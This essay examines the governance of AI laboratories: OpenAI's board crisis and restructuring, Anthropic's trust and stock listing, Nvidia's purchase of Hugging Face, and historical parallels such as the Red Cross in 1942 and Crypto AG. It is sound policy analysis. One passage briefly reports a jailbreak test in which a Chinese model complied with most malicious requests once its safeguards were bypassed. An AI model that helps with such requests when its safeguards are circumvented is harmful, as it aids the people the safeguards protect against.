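OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology. Many employees stood to lose money because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned in less than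 a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The board may have been wrong to dismiss him. It gave the public little explanation, and a law firm that later reviewed the affair concluded that his conduct had not required dismissal. But the board would have faced the same threat even if it had been right. A charter can restrict what happens to a laboratory's property, but much of the laboratory's value lies in what its staff know. If a laboratory also rents its computers from a company that wants to hire those staff, its board can be legally in the right and still have to back down. A laboratory in Davos in the same position would have been just as weak. It would be safer if it owned its computers and did not pay its researchers in shares.

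### The recapitalisation of 2025

OpenAI next proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business altogether. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began a review in October 2024, and her counterpart in California, Rob Bonta, worked with her. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After pressure from both officials, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. On 28 October Jennings announced that she would not object to the revised plan, and named the conditions that she had secured:

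- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation, and it can remove them.
- The corporation has the same mission as the nonprofit and must use the principles of the 2018 charter to carry it out.
- When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
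- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation OpenAI Group. At the closing, the Foundation held 26 percent of the Group, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation's stake has probably shrunk since then, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. That would have reduced the stake to about 22 percent if the Foundation bought no new shares. But the Foundation's power over the board comes from special voting rights, so it does not depend on the size of the stake.

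Investors gained a great deal from the change, because it removed the cap on their returns. Under the 2019 rules, once every investor had reached the cap, all further profit would have gone to the nonprofit. The attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control, but the Foundation now has only its stake and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

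Critics doubt that the nonprofit's control means much. Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it "is illusory because there is no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values". The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman, but the dismissal did not last, which tends to support Weissman's view. Seven of the eight Foundation directors whom OpenAI lists, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. A second director was due to leave the Group's board within a year, which would still leave six directors on both boards, supervising themselves.

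The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate before stopping a profitable release. Nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so stopping one would reduce the money it has for charitable work. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, counts that wealth among the plan's advantages because it makes the Foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. The Foundation could do a lot of good with the money, and it has promised $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's cybersecurity risks. But a supervisor with no shares in OpenAI would find it easier to stop a release.

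OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). A month earlier, Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had lost a lawsuit to undo OpenAI's conversion. The judge dismissed the case after a jury found that he had sued too late (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts*), so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promise. His lawyer said he would appeal.

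The American government might also become a shareholder in OpenAI. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reported in June that the company was discussing this with the Trump administration. Ordinary shares would not let the government appoint directors, but it would hardly need to, because it also regulates the company and buys its products. Other countries would have one more reason to see OpenAI as an American institution.

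### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its certificate of incorporation states that its public benefit purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The company created a trust to give people other than investors a reason and the power to pursue this purpose. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors and hold a special class of shares, Class T, used only to elect directors.

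Anthropic's trust could at first elect one of five directors, and its share was to grow to a majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by early October 2026 it could elect four of seven, but one of those four seats was empty, which left the trust without a majority. If the six sitting directors had split three against three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie.

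*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised an older weakness. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic had not disclosed how large that majority had to be. The lawyers who described the design in 2023 defended this rule as a failsafe that protects shareholders from bad trustees. Trustees who answered to nobody might indeed follow an eccentric idea of what humanity needs, but shareholders could also use the rule against good trustees who had cost them money. The size of the majority matters because a few large investors could perhaps assemble 60 percent, while 90 percent would require almost everyone.

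Loops found no such override in the company's certificate, which lets shareholders convert the Class T share only if the trust agrees. He presumed the override was in the trust agreement, which was not public.

### The effect of Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. Public shareholders have very little power over the company. Its seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the ordinary shares carry the other 49.9 percent. The founders decide by majority how to use their share, so any four of them can outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters.

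The founders gained influence over the trust as well. The trust chooses three directors, and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote. But that director can take office only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust's power over the board has therefore helped a founder gain a say over the trust's nominee for the seventh seat.

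The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It can only choose directors who might do so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, who have special voting shares, side with them. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left. At that point the directors will also serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow down anyone trying to take over the board.

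The listing has protected Anthropic's purpose from outside investors by relying on the company's founders. That is reasonable if the founders are the people most committed to the purpose, but it leaves the purpose exposed if they change their minds. Lab42 has the same weakness on a much smaller scale.

Shareholders did gain one right under Delaware law, which lets the owners of 2 percent of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance the three interests. At Anthropic's valuation in May, 2 percent was worth about $19 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, which is about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. A charity could afford that and sue for more attention to safety, but an investment fund could sue for less attention to it. Courts give directors wide discretion in either case.

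Anthropic's financial commitments put more serious pressure on it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford to pause for some months, but a pause of several years might ruin it, no matter who elected its board. Amazon and Google, two of its largest suppliers, also each own a stake in it worth more than $100 billion. Their shares carry no general vote, which limits their power as owners, but they still have leverage as suppliers.

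On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Head Topics reports that Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. No public dispute between the trust and the founders has yet provided that test.

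Even a trust fully independent of investors would not make Anthropic neutral between countries. One trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs a national security think tank in Washington and has worked for the National Security Council and the State Department, according to Anthropic. His experience may help the trust, but Chinese officials would presumably not see him as representing humanity as a whole.

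### A policy that the company could rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was much less protected from change than the company's purpose. In the policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic set out the safeguards it would need before developing more dangerous models and promised to pause if they were inadequate. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Neither shareholders nor any public official had to approve the change.

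A reasonable argument for it is that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones may overtake it, leaving the world no safer. But a company with close rivals can make this argument at almost any time, and a pause is most likely to matter when rivals are close. With an entrenched promise, Anthropic would have had to persuade someone outside the company that circumstances had changed enough.

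On the same day, the American defence secretary gave Anthropic his ultimatum over its two restrictions on military use. Those restrictions were also company policy, and Anthropic kept them despite considerable harm to itself. There is no sign that the two decisions were connected. The managers could have rewritten either policy, but they changed one because of competition and kept the other despite a government's threat. Their convictions evidently mattered more than the legal status of the rule. An entrenched rule has the advantage that outsiders can rely on it without knowing what the managers believe.

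### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and data. According to Nvidia, more than 18 million people use it, and it holds more than 3 million models. It has been commercially neutral, since its users could work with any company's chips or cloud services. In February 2026, Parsers VC's *Hugging Face Prioritizes Openness, Rejects Nvidia's $500M Bid* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia to preserve this neutrality. Seven months later, Hugging Face agreed to sell the whole company to Nvidia for $12.93 billion.

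Estrada (2026) puts the price at about 86 times annual revenue and attributes it to the platform's position at the centre of open-source AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder, keep supporting competing chips and clouds, and not require developers to use Nvidia's computing power. But his announcement included no penalty for breaking these promises and named no outside body that could enforce them. Nvidia could also favour its own chips without breaking these promises, for example by making new features work on those chips first.

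The sale has not closed, and Nvidia expects it to close in the first half of 2027. US Justice Department officials have asked whether it would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such inquiries often end without action. But if the department demanded conditions and a court adopted them, Huang's promises could become legally binding. Users also have some protection because they can copy most open models to another site, but it would be hard to persuade 18 million people to move to the same one.

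Hugging Face's owners could sell it whenever they liked, so its neutrality depended on their continuing to want it. If they had first given a controlling stake to a foundation whose purpose was to keep the company neutral, Nvidia would have had to deal with trustees legally bound to refuse an offer that threatened its neutrality.

### Whether location mattered

OpenAI's nonprofit kept control in 2025 because officials who held no shares in the company could oppose the company's plan. No outsider had similar power to protect Anthropic's promise to pause, and the company dropped it. No charter protected Hugging Face's neutrality either, so its owners were free to agree to a sale that puts that neutrality at risk. By contrast, OpenAI's board failed in 2023 only because it lacked the means to use its rights, which were never in doubt.

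OpenAI's location mattered because it gave two state attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, power over it as a Delaware nonprofit based in California. Their power did not depend on neutrality, since both states are part of a great power. A foundation supervisor in Switzerland would have had comparable powers, but so would one in Denmark, which is a NATO member.

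A neutral country may still be a better place for the supervisor. Jennings represented all of humanity, but only the voters of Delaware, a state of about a million people, can remove her from office. The Chinese and Indian governments have little reason to expect her to put their citizens' interests before an American company's. A Swiss federal office does not answer to humanity either, but it has less to gain from American leadership in AI. The same is true of offices in many small countries, neutral or not.

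To avoid relying on a single office, a laboratory's deed could also let scientific academies in several countries each appoint a trustee. It could require most of those trustees to approve any sale of models or patents, and allow each academy to take the board to arbitration. The founder would have to leave out of the deed the right to change the laboratory's purpose after ten years. Leaving it out would cost nothing, and any foreign government could confirm the omission by reading the deed.

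## What serving humanity would require

A small institute with its own endowment, a strict deed and trustees from several countries could probably refuse most demands from governments, companies and donors. The fourth premise is that it will then serve humanity. It may not, because the people who decide what it does may serve themselves or misjudge what everyone else needs.

### Beneficiary, principal and judge

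When a vet treats a dog, the dog is the beneficiary, because the treatment is for its good. The owner is the principal, the party entitled to give the vet instructions. If the treatment goes badly wrong, the vet answers to a professional board, which is the judge of whether the vet did the job properly.

A charter that promises to serve humanity identifies who should benefit, but not who should direct the work. Eight billion people cannot instruct a director or review a research programme, so somebody has to do both for them. OpenAI promised from the start to benefit humanity, and its directors, employees, investors and two attorneys general have since fought over who may decide what that involves. If a laboratory takes no instructions from governments or companies, its founder, board or senior researchers will direct its work by default, and they will usually judge the results as well.

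An institution can serve its own staff even when no outsider has captured it. Adam Smith described how this happened at Oxford, where he had studied, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). The professors governed themselves and lived on endowments, so they did not need their students' fees. Smith wrote that most of them had long ago given up even pretending to teach. He thought teachers who supervise one another will each overlook a colleague's neglect if the colleague overlooks theirs.

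The staff of an AI laboratory would more likely work hard on the wrong things. Researchers make their names with new and difficult results, so they may neglect routine work such as checking whether a cheap chatbot gives Nigerian mothers safe medical advice. A founder with a theory of intelligence could spend the whole endowment on it. This need not happen. The Wellcome Trust, a British foundation with a very large endowment and no owner, has paid for a great deal of useful medical research. But the fourth premise is false as a general claim, because independence from outsiders does not give insiders good aims or judgement.

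### Welfare, access and consent

People who sincerely want to serve humanity can disagree about what this means. Some want to raise total welfare as much as possible, whoever benefits. Others want equal access, so that a scientist in Kampala has the same chance to use the technology as one in Zurich. Still others think a laboratory should act only with the consent of the people its work affects.

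Scarce computing power brings these aims into conflict. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 advanced chips, which provide about 8.8 million hours of chip time a year. One of its own teams wants all of that time to train a model that could help design a better drug for tuberculosis. The team thinks it has a 10 percent chance of success, and success would save 200,000 lives. Meanwhile, 400 groups in poor countries ask for about 22,000 hours each to forecast local weather, spot crop diseases or translate health advice. Each project would save 25 lives on average.

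If only welfare matters, the tuberculosis team should get the chips, because its project would save 20,000 lives on average (10 percent of 200,000) and the small projects only 10,000 (400 × 25). If equal access matters most, the 400 groups should get them. These comparisons leave out consent. The tuberculosis model needs patients' medical records from several countries, and patients in some of them refuse because a company misused their data before. Without those records, the chance of success falls to 4 percent and the expected lives saved to 8,000. A laboratory that cared only about welfare would have a reason to use the records anyway. One that required consent could not use them, so it would do better to support the small projects, which would save more lives on average.

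It also matters who judges, because the 10 percent figure comes from the team that wants the chips. If the true chance is 5 percent, the two options save the same number of lives, and few outsiders could tell which figure is right.

Equal chip time is little use to a group without reliable electricity or a programmer, and the groups that apply are the ones that heard about the offer and could write a good application. Consent is hard to define because a new drug or a dangerous model may affect almost everyone. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle of including everyone affected, taken literally, would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. If a single refusal could stop a project, the laboratory would do nothing.

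Asking people is still worthwhile, partly because they know things the experts don't. In southern African villages in the 2000s, donors paid for roundabouts that pumped water as children played on them. Many villagers had not asked for these and preferred their old hand pumps. The Guardian calculated that children would have to play for 27 hours a day to supply as many people as the makers had promised.

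A laboratory could reasonably compare projects by welfare, reserve a share of its chips for poorer institutions, and let people refuse the use of their own data. In the example, reserving a third of the chips would delay the tuberculosis model from 12 months to 18, and some people would die during the delay. But it would also keep the laboratory's own researchers from taking all the chips whenever they could produce a large enough estimate of the welfare gains.

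### ICAIN and access to computing power

The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which gives its partners access to supercomputers, comes closest to the second aim. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) and the federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne launched it with international partners at Davos in January 2024. According to the FDFA's *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024), ICAIN is meant to produce AI that benefits people and the planet, is open to all and reduces inequality between countries.

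ICAIN matches research projects with computers and experts, but is not itself a laboratory. Swissinfo's *How a Swiss-led global network fosters greater access to AI* lists its other founding members as a European network of AI researchers, the training organisation Data Science Africa, and supercomputing centres in Switzerland and Finland. ICAIN's first projects included two in Africa and one with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which hopes that language models can help it make sense of field notes and plan its operations. Blaise Robert, who advises the ICRC on AI, valued the chance to keep full control of its data and did not want to depend on anyone who could later cause trouble for its work.

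By July 2025 ICAIN's researchers could present several tools. Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes Meditron, a medical language model that doctors can test and correct for local conditions, and Legitron, which answers questions about the law of war. However, researchers in Lausanne had released the first Meditron before ICAIN began, so the network cannot take all the credit. Speakers at the same event said that such projects had to show measurable effects to win further funding. Working software is a reasonable result after eighteen months, but it does not show that patients are healthier or harvests are better.

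The network's legal form took longer. The foreign ministry told Swissinfo that it did not want to control ICAIN. It planned an independent legal entity in Switzerland to remove any suspicion of political interference. In July 2025 a Swiss state secretary, Bernard Maissen, still spoke of turning the network into an institution. In the spring of 2026 ICT4Peace listed Katharina Frey, who had promoted ICAIN from inside the ministry, under "ICAIN, ETH", so the university apparently still hosted the network.

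It is much clearer whom ICAIN is meant to benefit than whom it answers to. Six of its seven founding members are European, and the foreign ministry ties the network to a strategy for representing Swiss interests. African researchers have gained from it, but if the Europeans lost interest, Data Science Africa could not supply a supercomputer in their place. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch Switzerland, a group that monitors the effects of automated systems, welcomed alternatives to the big companies but told Swissinfo that ICAIN should also make AI itself more just and sustainable. Her objection applies to equal access generally, because the case for equal access rests on the assumption that people need more AI.

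A company can also pay for projects like these. In July 2026, researchers from Ghana, India, Canada and Argentina presented work in Geneva that Microsoft had helped support, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI for the Global Majority teams present their research* (2026).

### The Red Cross in October 1942

The ICRC's neutrality is supposed to serve its humanitarian purpose, but during the Second World War the two conflicted. Its leaders knew of the genocide of the Jews by the summer of 1942, according to *Dialogue with the past*, a 2002 address by Bugnion, one of the organisation's directors. That summer the Committee considered a public appeal about the bombing of cities, the blockade, the deportation and massacre of civilians, and prisoners of war not protected by the 1929 Geneva Convention. The draft was fairly even-handed, since the Allies were also bombing and blockading.

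Arolsen Archives' *The powerlessness of the ICRC during the Nazi period* reports, citing the historian Jean-Claude Favez, that 21 of the Committee's 23 members supported an appeal that autumn. On 14 October, however, the Committee decided against it. Even the appeal's strongest supporters thought it would change nothing. Members also feared for their work with prisoners of war, most of whom were in German hands. Farré (2012), in *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)*, notes that the American Red Cross alone shipped more than 200,000 tonnes of goods to Allied prisoners during the war, and that the ICRC was essential to delivering them. An angry German government could have stopped these deliveries.

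The neutral host state also influenced the decision. Philipp Etter, who sat on both the Committee and the Swiss Federal Council, spoke against the appeal, as the government wished. Bugnion thinks this helped decide the matter. Switzerland had closed its border to Jewish refugees in August and had reasons not to provoke Germany. All the Committee's members were Swiss, which Pictet later counted as an advantage for a neutral intermediary. Farré writes that officials in Bern regarded the ICRC as an instrument of Swiss foreign policy.

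In 1997 the ICRC's director of archives spoke of a "moral failure", according to JTA's *Red Cross official apologizes for group's stance in Holocaust* (1997), and the ICRC now calls its response to the genocide the greatest failure in its history. Still, an appeal might not have saved anyone. Moreillon, a senior ICRC official, did not believe it would have, and he argued that the Committee's information in October 1942 was mostly indirect and incomplete. But he conceded that in some countries the ICRC had not tried every means of protecting more people, according to JTA's *Red Cross admits failing to save Jews during war*.

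Bugnion considers the timidity of the ICRC's private protests worse than its public silence. Its leaders sent no letter to Hitler and no senior mission to Berlin, and they made no high-level approaches for the victims until 1944. This criticism seems right, because keeping quiet in public to protect the prisoners might have been defensible if the Committee had pressed hard in private for the people being deported. Instead, its neutrality mainly protected its existing work, at the expense of people it could not reach.

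The ICRC later reorganised its relations with Switzerland to secure its independence. Its policy on speaking out allows it to publicly condemn a breach of the law if the breach is serious and repeated, private approaches have failed, its evidence is reliable, and publicity would help the victims. A laboratory would need to adopt a similar rule before its first crisis, while nobody knows which government the rule will be used against.

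### Protecting hospitals in a war

Suppose a government at war asks a neutral laboratory to help protect its hospitals from cyberattack. The laboratory has a model that finds weaknesses in software and suggests repairs. The humanitarian case for helping is strong, since a hospital that loses its computers may have to cancel operations and turn ambulances away. The other side has little reason to complain, because the laws of war forbid it to attack hospitals.

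The help would still have some military effect. Hospitals treat wounded soldiers, who may return to the front, and the government could move its own computer experts from hospitals to the army. Humanitarian law has accepted the first effect since 1864, when the first Geneva Convention declared military hospitals neutral even though their patients were soldiers. A more serious problem is that hospitals and armies use much of the same software, so a model that repairs one system could help its user break into the other.

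The laboratory could reduce this danger by keeping the model to itself, examining only hospital systems and sending repairs instead of a list of weaknesses. It should offer the same service to the other side's hospitals, whichever side started the war, because patients in both countries need working ventilators. If the host country's sanctions forbid this, the laboratory would have to ask for a humanitarian exemption. It could publish each repair after hospitals on both sides have had time to install it, because publication also shows attackers where to look.

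The laboratory would face a harder choice if, while defending the hospitals, it found good evidence of which government was attacking them. If it named that government, the government would probably call the laboratory a tool of the enemy and shut it out of the country's own hospitals. If it said nothing, the attacks might continue. The laboratory could first warn the government privately and set a deadline, but if the attacks continued after that, an institution that serves humanity should publish the evidence. Its neutrality would then have to mean treating the next attacker the same way, whichever side it was on.

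### The case for siding with democracies

Some people think a laboratory would serve humanity better by taking sides. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed in October 2024 that democracies form an "entente" to secure their supply of chips, deny chips to their adversaries and use a lead in AI to gain military superiority. The democracies would also share the benefits with countries that joined them, until their rivals found it better to stop competing and accept the same terms.

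Amodei later developed this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He argues that dictators today are limited by their need for soldiers, police and informers, some of whom may refuse to obey. AI could do much of their work, so a government that controlled it might become almost impossible to overthrow. That government could also use AI to dominate other countries. Amodei thinks China's ruling party has the clearest path to this kind of power, and that the Chinese people, who have no say in what their government does, would be the most likely to suffer from it.

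If he is right, a neutral laboratory that gave everyone equal access to frontier models could do great harm. The same model would help a hospital in Shanghai and the police in Xinjiang, and the laboratory could not ensure that only the hospital used it. A laboratory that is neutral between a government that represses its people and one that voters can remove is also not obviously neutral towards the people who live under them.

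Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also argues that if American and Chinese developers are nearly level, each will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and their governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, leaving more room for caution. It expects China to be more willing to negotiate about safety when the United States is well ahead. Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips.

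Amodei does not trust democracies completely. He ranks them second among the threats, after China's ruling party and before AI companies, and opposes domestic mass surveillance and propaganda by any government. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) says AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Supporters of a neutral laboratory would agree, but Amodei wants checks on both within a coalition open to countries that meet its standards. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) goes further and proposes slowing AI development. The last of its three steps is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

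### The reply from excluded powers

Critics reply that a power shut out of the coalition will race to catch up and refuse to follow its rules. China's reaction to the September essay supports this. Its commerce ministry dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state newspaper China Daily wrote that a safety framework without China "is not quite global" (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). The Global Times argued that excluding China would make people more likely to lose control of AI (NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). These newspapers serve a government that wants the chips, so their objections are self-interested, but they are still good evidence of how that government would treat the coalition's rules.

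Independent critics have also raised objections. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. The first question is more troubling, because a government that expects to be permanently inferior in two years has a reason to act now. The physicist Max Tegmark objected to the original strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He thinks developers are closer to building artificial general intelligence than to knowing how to control it, so whoever wins the race may be unable to control what they have built.

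The fear of a race only partly supports neutrality. China was already racing, and a neutral laboratory would not make it stop. China may also be unable to catch up. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If the coalition can keep its lead, an excluded rival may resent its exclusion but be unable to do much about it for several years.

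The danger that rivals will reject the results is more serious, especially for safety research. Anthropic reports a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The finding may well be correct, but an official in Beijing can dismiss it as American propaganda. The same result would be harder to dismiss if it came from a laboratory that employed Chinese scientists and had a record of criticising American models.

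So the best answer depends on what the laboratory does. The case for siding with democracies is strong for a laboratory that builds frontier models, because whoever receives the models gains power over other people. It is much weaker for one that tests models or protects hospitals, because every country benefits if its rivals have fewer accidents. Even governments that distrust each other can recognise this shared interest. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* called for the two countries to discuss a slower pace of AI development, and the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI after their leaders met in September.

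A coalition of democracies would also have trouble claiming to act for humanity. In 2025 the V-Dem Institute in Sweden estimated that 72 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies. This figure includes India, which V-Dem rates more severely than many governments do. The coalition would have no mandate from most of humanity, although many of the governments it left out also lack a real mandate from their own people.

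### Ways of giving humanity a voice

Kumari (2026) asks in *AI slow down* whether the rest of the world can have a say if the United States and China set the pace of AI. To give it one, a laboratory could start with **state representation**, which CERN uses, and offer every country a seat. Governments can tax, sign treaties and keep an institution going for decades. But equal votes would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Votes weighted by population would give India and China together more than a third of the total. Under either system, delegates from dictatorships would represent people who did not choose their government.

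The **UN's scientific panel on AI** is less dependent on governments. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, much as the think tank foraus had proposed six years earlier. Its 40 experts come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity. They assess research and publish reports, which governments can discuss at a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue first met in Geneva in the week of 6 July 2026, during IEEE's *Geneva Digital Week 2026* (2026). The panel could judge a laboratory's work competently, but it cannot instruct anyone, and military uses are outside its remit. Scientists are also not a cross-section of humanity. The United States, which has the leading developers, voted against the panel's members in the General Assembly in February 2026, so it may ignore their reports.

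A **citizens' assembly** would come closer to a cross-section of humanity. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them time to hear experts and argue, and ask them for recommendations. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people discussed climate change before and during the UN summit in Glasgow. A lottery that gives every person an equal chance would give about 17 of 100 seats each to people from India and China, four to people from the United States, and probably none to anyone from Switzerland. An assembly would be well suited to deciding how a laboratory should weigh one large disease project against 400 small ones, but less suited to judging whether the disease project has a 5 or a 10 percent chance of success. The organisers also choose the question and the experts, and members from repressive countries may not dare to speak freely. Governments did not have to follow the Global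 Assembly's recommendations, and a laboratory could ignore its own assembly unless its charter said otherwise.

**Stakeholder boards** give seats to particular groups, such as patients, researchers and charities, but organised groups fill the seats. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* describes an open call for comments on the summit, but even that was unlikely to bring an answer from a farmer in Malawi. Elections do not easily solve this. In 2000 the body that manages the internet's address system let users around the world elect five of its directors. Only about 34,000 people voted, and the body soon dropped the elections.

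The Global Fund, which pays for the treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has a better design. Its board has ten votes for donors and ten for the countries and communities that receive its help, including people who live with the diseases. A decision needs two-thirds of each group, so neither can decide alone how the money is spent. If a laboratory used this rule to allocate its chips, its researchers would have to persuade tuberculosis patients and African universities as well as its funders. People who are not yet born could not choose a representative as patients can, although a mistake with a frontier model might harm them most.

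## When outsiders have reason to trust a laboratory

A laboratory with a strict deed and a fair board would still have to convince people who cannot see inside it. The fifth premise is that outsiders can tell whether a laboratory is independent and keeps to its purpose. Being in a neutral country does not guarantee this. For decades, governments around the world bought cipher machines from a Swiss company without knowing that two foreign intelligence services owned it.

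### Trust and trustworthiness

People can trust an institution that does not deserve it or distrust one that does. A patient may believe a charming quack and refuse a vaccine from an honest doctor. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, thinks it is a mistake to aim for more trust in general. She thinks people should try to trust the trustworthy and no one else, where trustworthy means competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. She has said that she trusts a certain teacher to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

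The American political scientist Russell Hardin placed more emphasis on motives. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argued that we typically trust someone because we think they have their own reasons to look after our interests, most often because they want to keep dealing with us. He called this "encapsulated interest". A village shopkeeper who needs the same customers next week has more reason to weigh goods honestly than a trader passing through.

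The two accounts require different evidence. An official in Brasília who followed O'Neill would want to see the laboratory's past results and admitted mistakes in a form her own experts could assess. O'Neill warns that publishing many documents may not help, because few readers can judge them. If the official followed Hardin, she would ask who pays the laboratory, who can dismiss its director and what it would lose by deceiving Brazil. She could not infer any of this from the laboratory's Swiss location.

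### How two intelligence services used a Swiss company

Crypto AG, based near Zug, made machines that governments used to encrypt their diplomatic and military messages. The fullest public account of the Swiss side of the affair is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by the delegation of six members of parliament that oversees the Swiss intelligence services (GPDel, in its German abbreviation). The delegation questioned 32 people and studied a secret American history of the operation.

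According to that history, American agencies began to use Crypto AG in the 1950s with the agreement of its Swedish owner. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly took over the company. The BND withdrew at the end of 1993, and the Americans continued the operation. Rodriguez writes in *Operation RUBICON* (2023) that it lasted until 2018 and that the company supplied manipulated machines to governments in more than 120 countries.

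Crypto AG sold secure encryption machines to some customers and weak ones to others, and the agencies could read messages from the weak ones with realistic effort. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) describes how an alliance of Danish, Swedish, German, Dutch and French agencies also read diplomatic messages by sharing what they knew about the weak machines. Sweden, like Switzerland, was neutral when the alliance began in 1976.

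A cipher company that cheats its customers normally risks losing all of them, so by Hardin's reasoning the buyers had grounds to think that the company's interests included their own. This reasoning failed because the owners wanted to read the messages more than they wanted profits, and the buyers did not know who the owners were. In O'Neill's terms, the buyers could see that the company was competent and delivered on time, but not that it was dishonest.

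The OWP's *The Crypto AG Scandal and the Question of Swiss Neutrality* cites a Washington Post report that the Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines because they suspected links to the West. The company's being based in Switzerland did not reassure them, and a neutral AI laboratory would have the most difficulty winning the trust of governments like these.

### What Swiss officials knew

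In 1977 the company's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence services owned it and made it build weaknesses into machines for export. The police turned to the army's signals office, which wanted to examine a suspicious machine from abroad but did not get one until 1982. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor conclusively refute the allegation.

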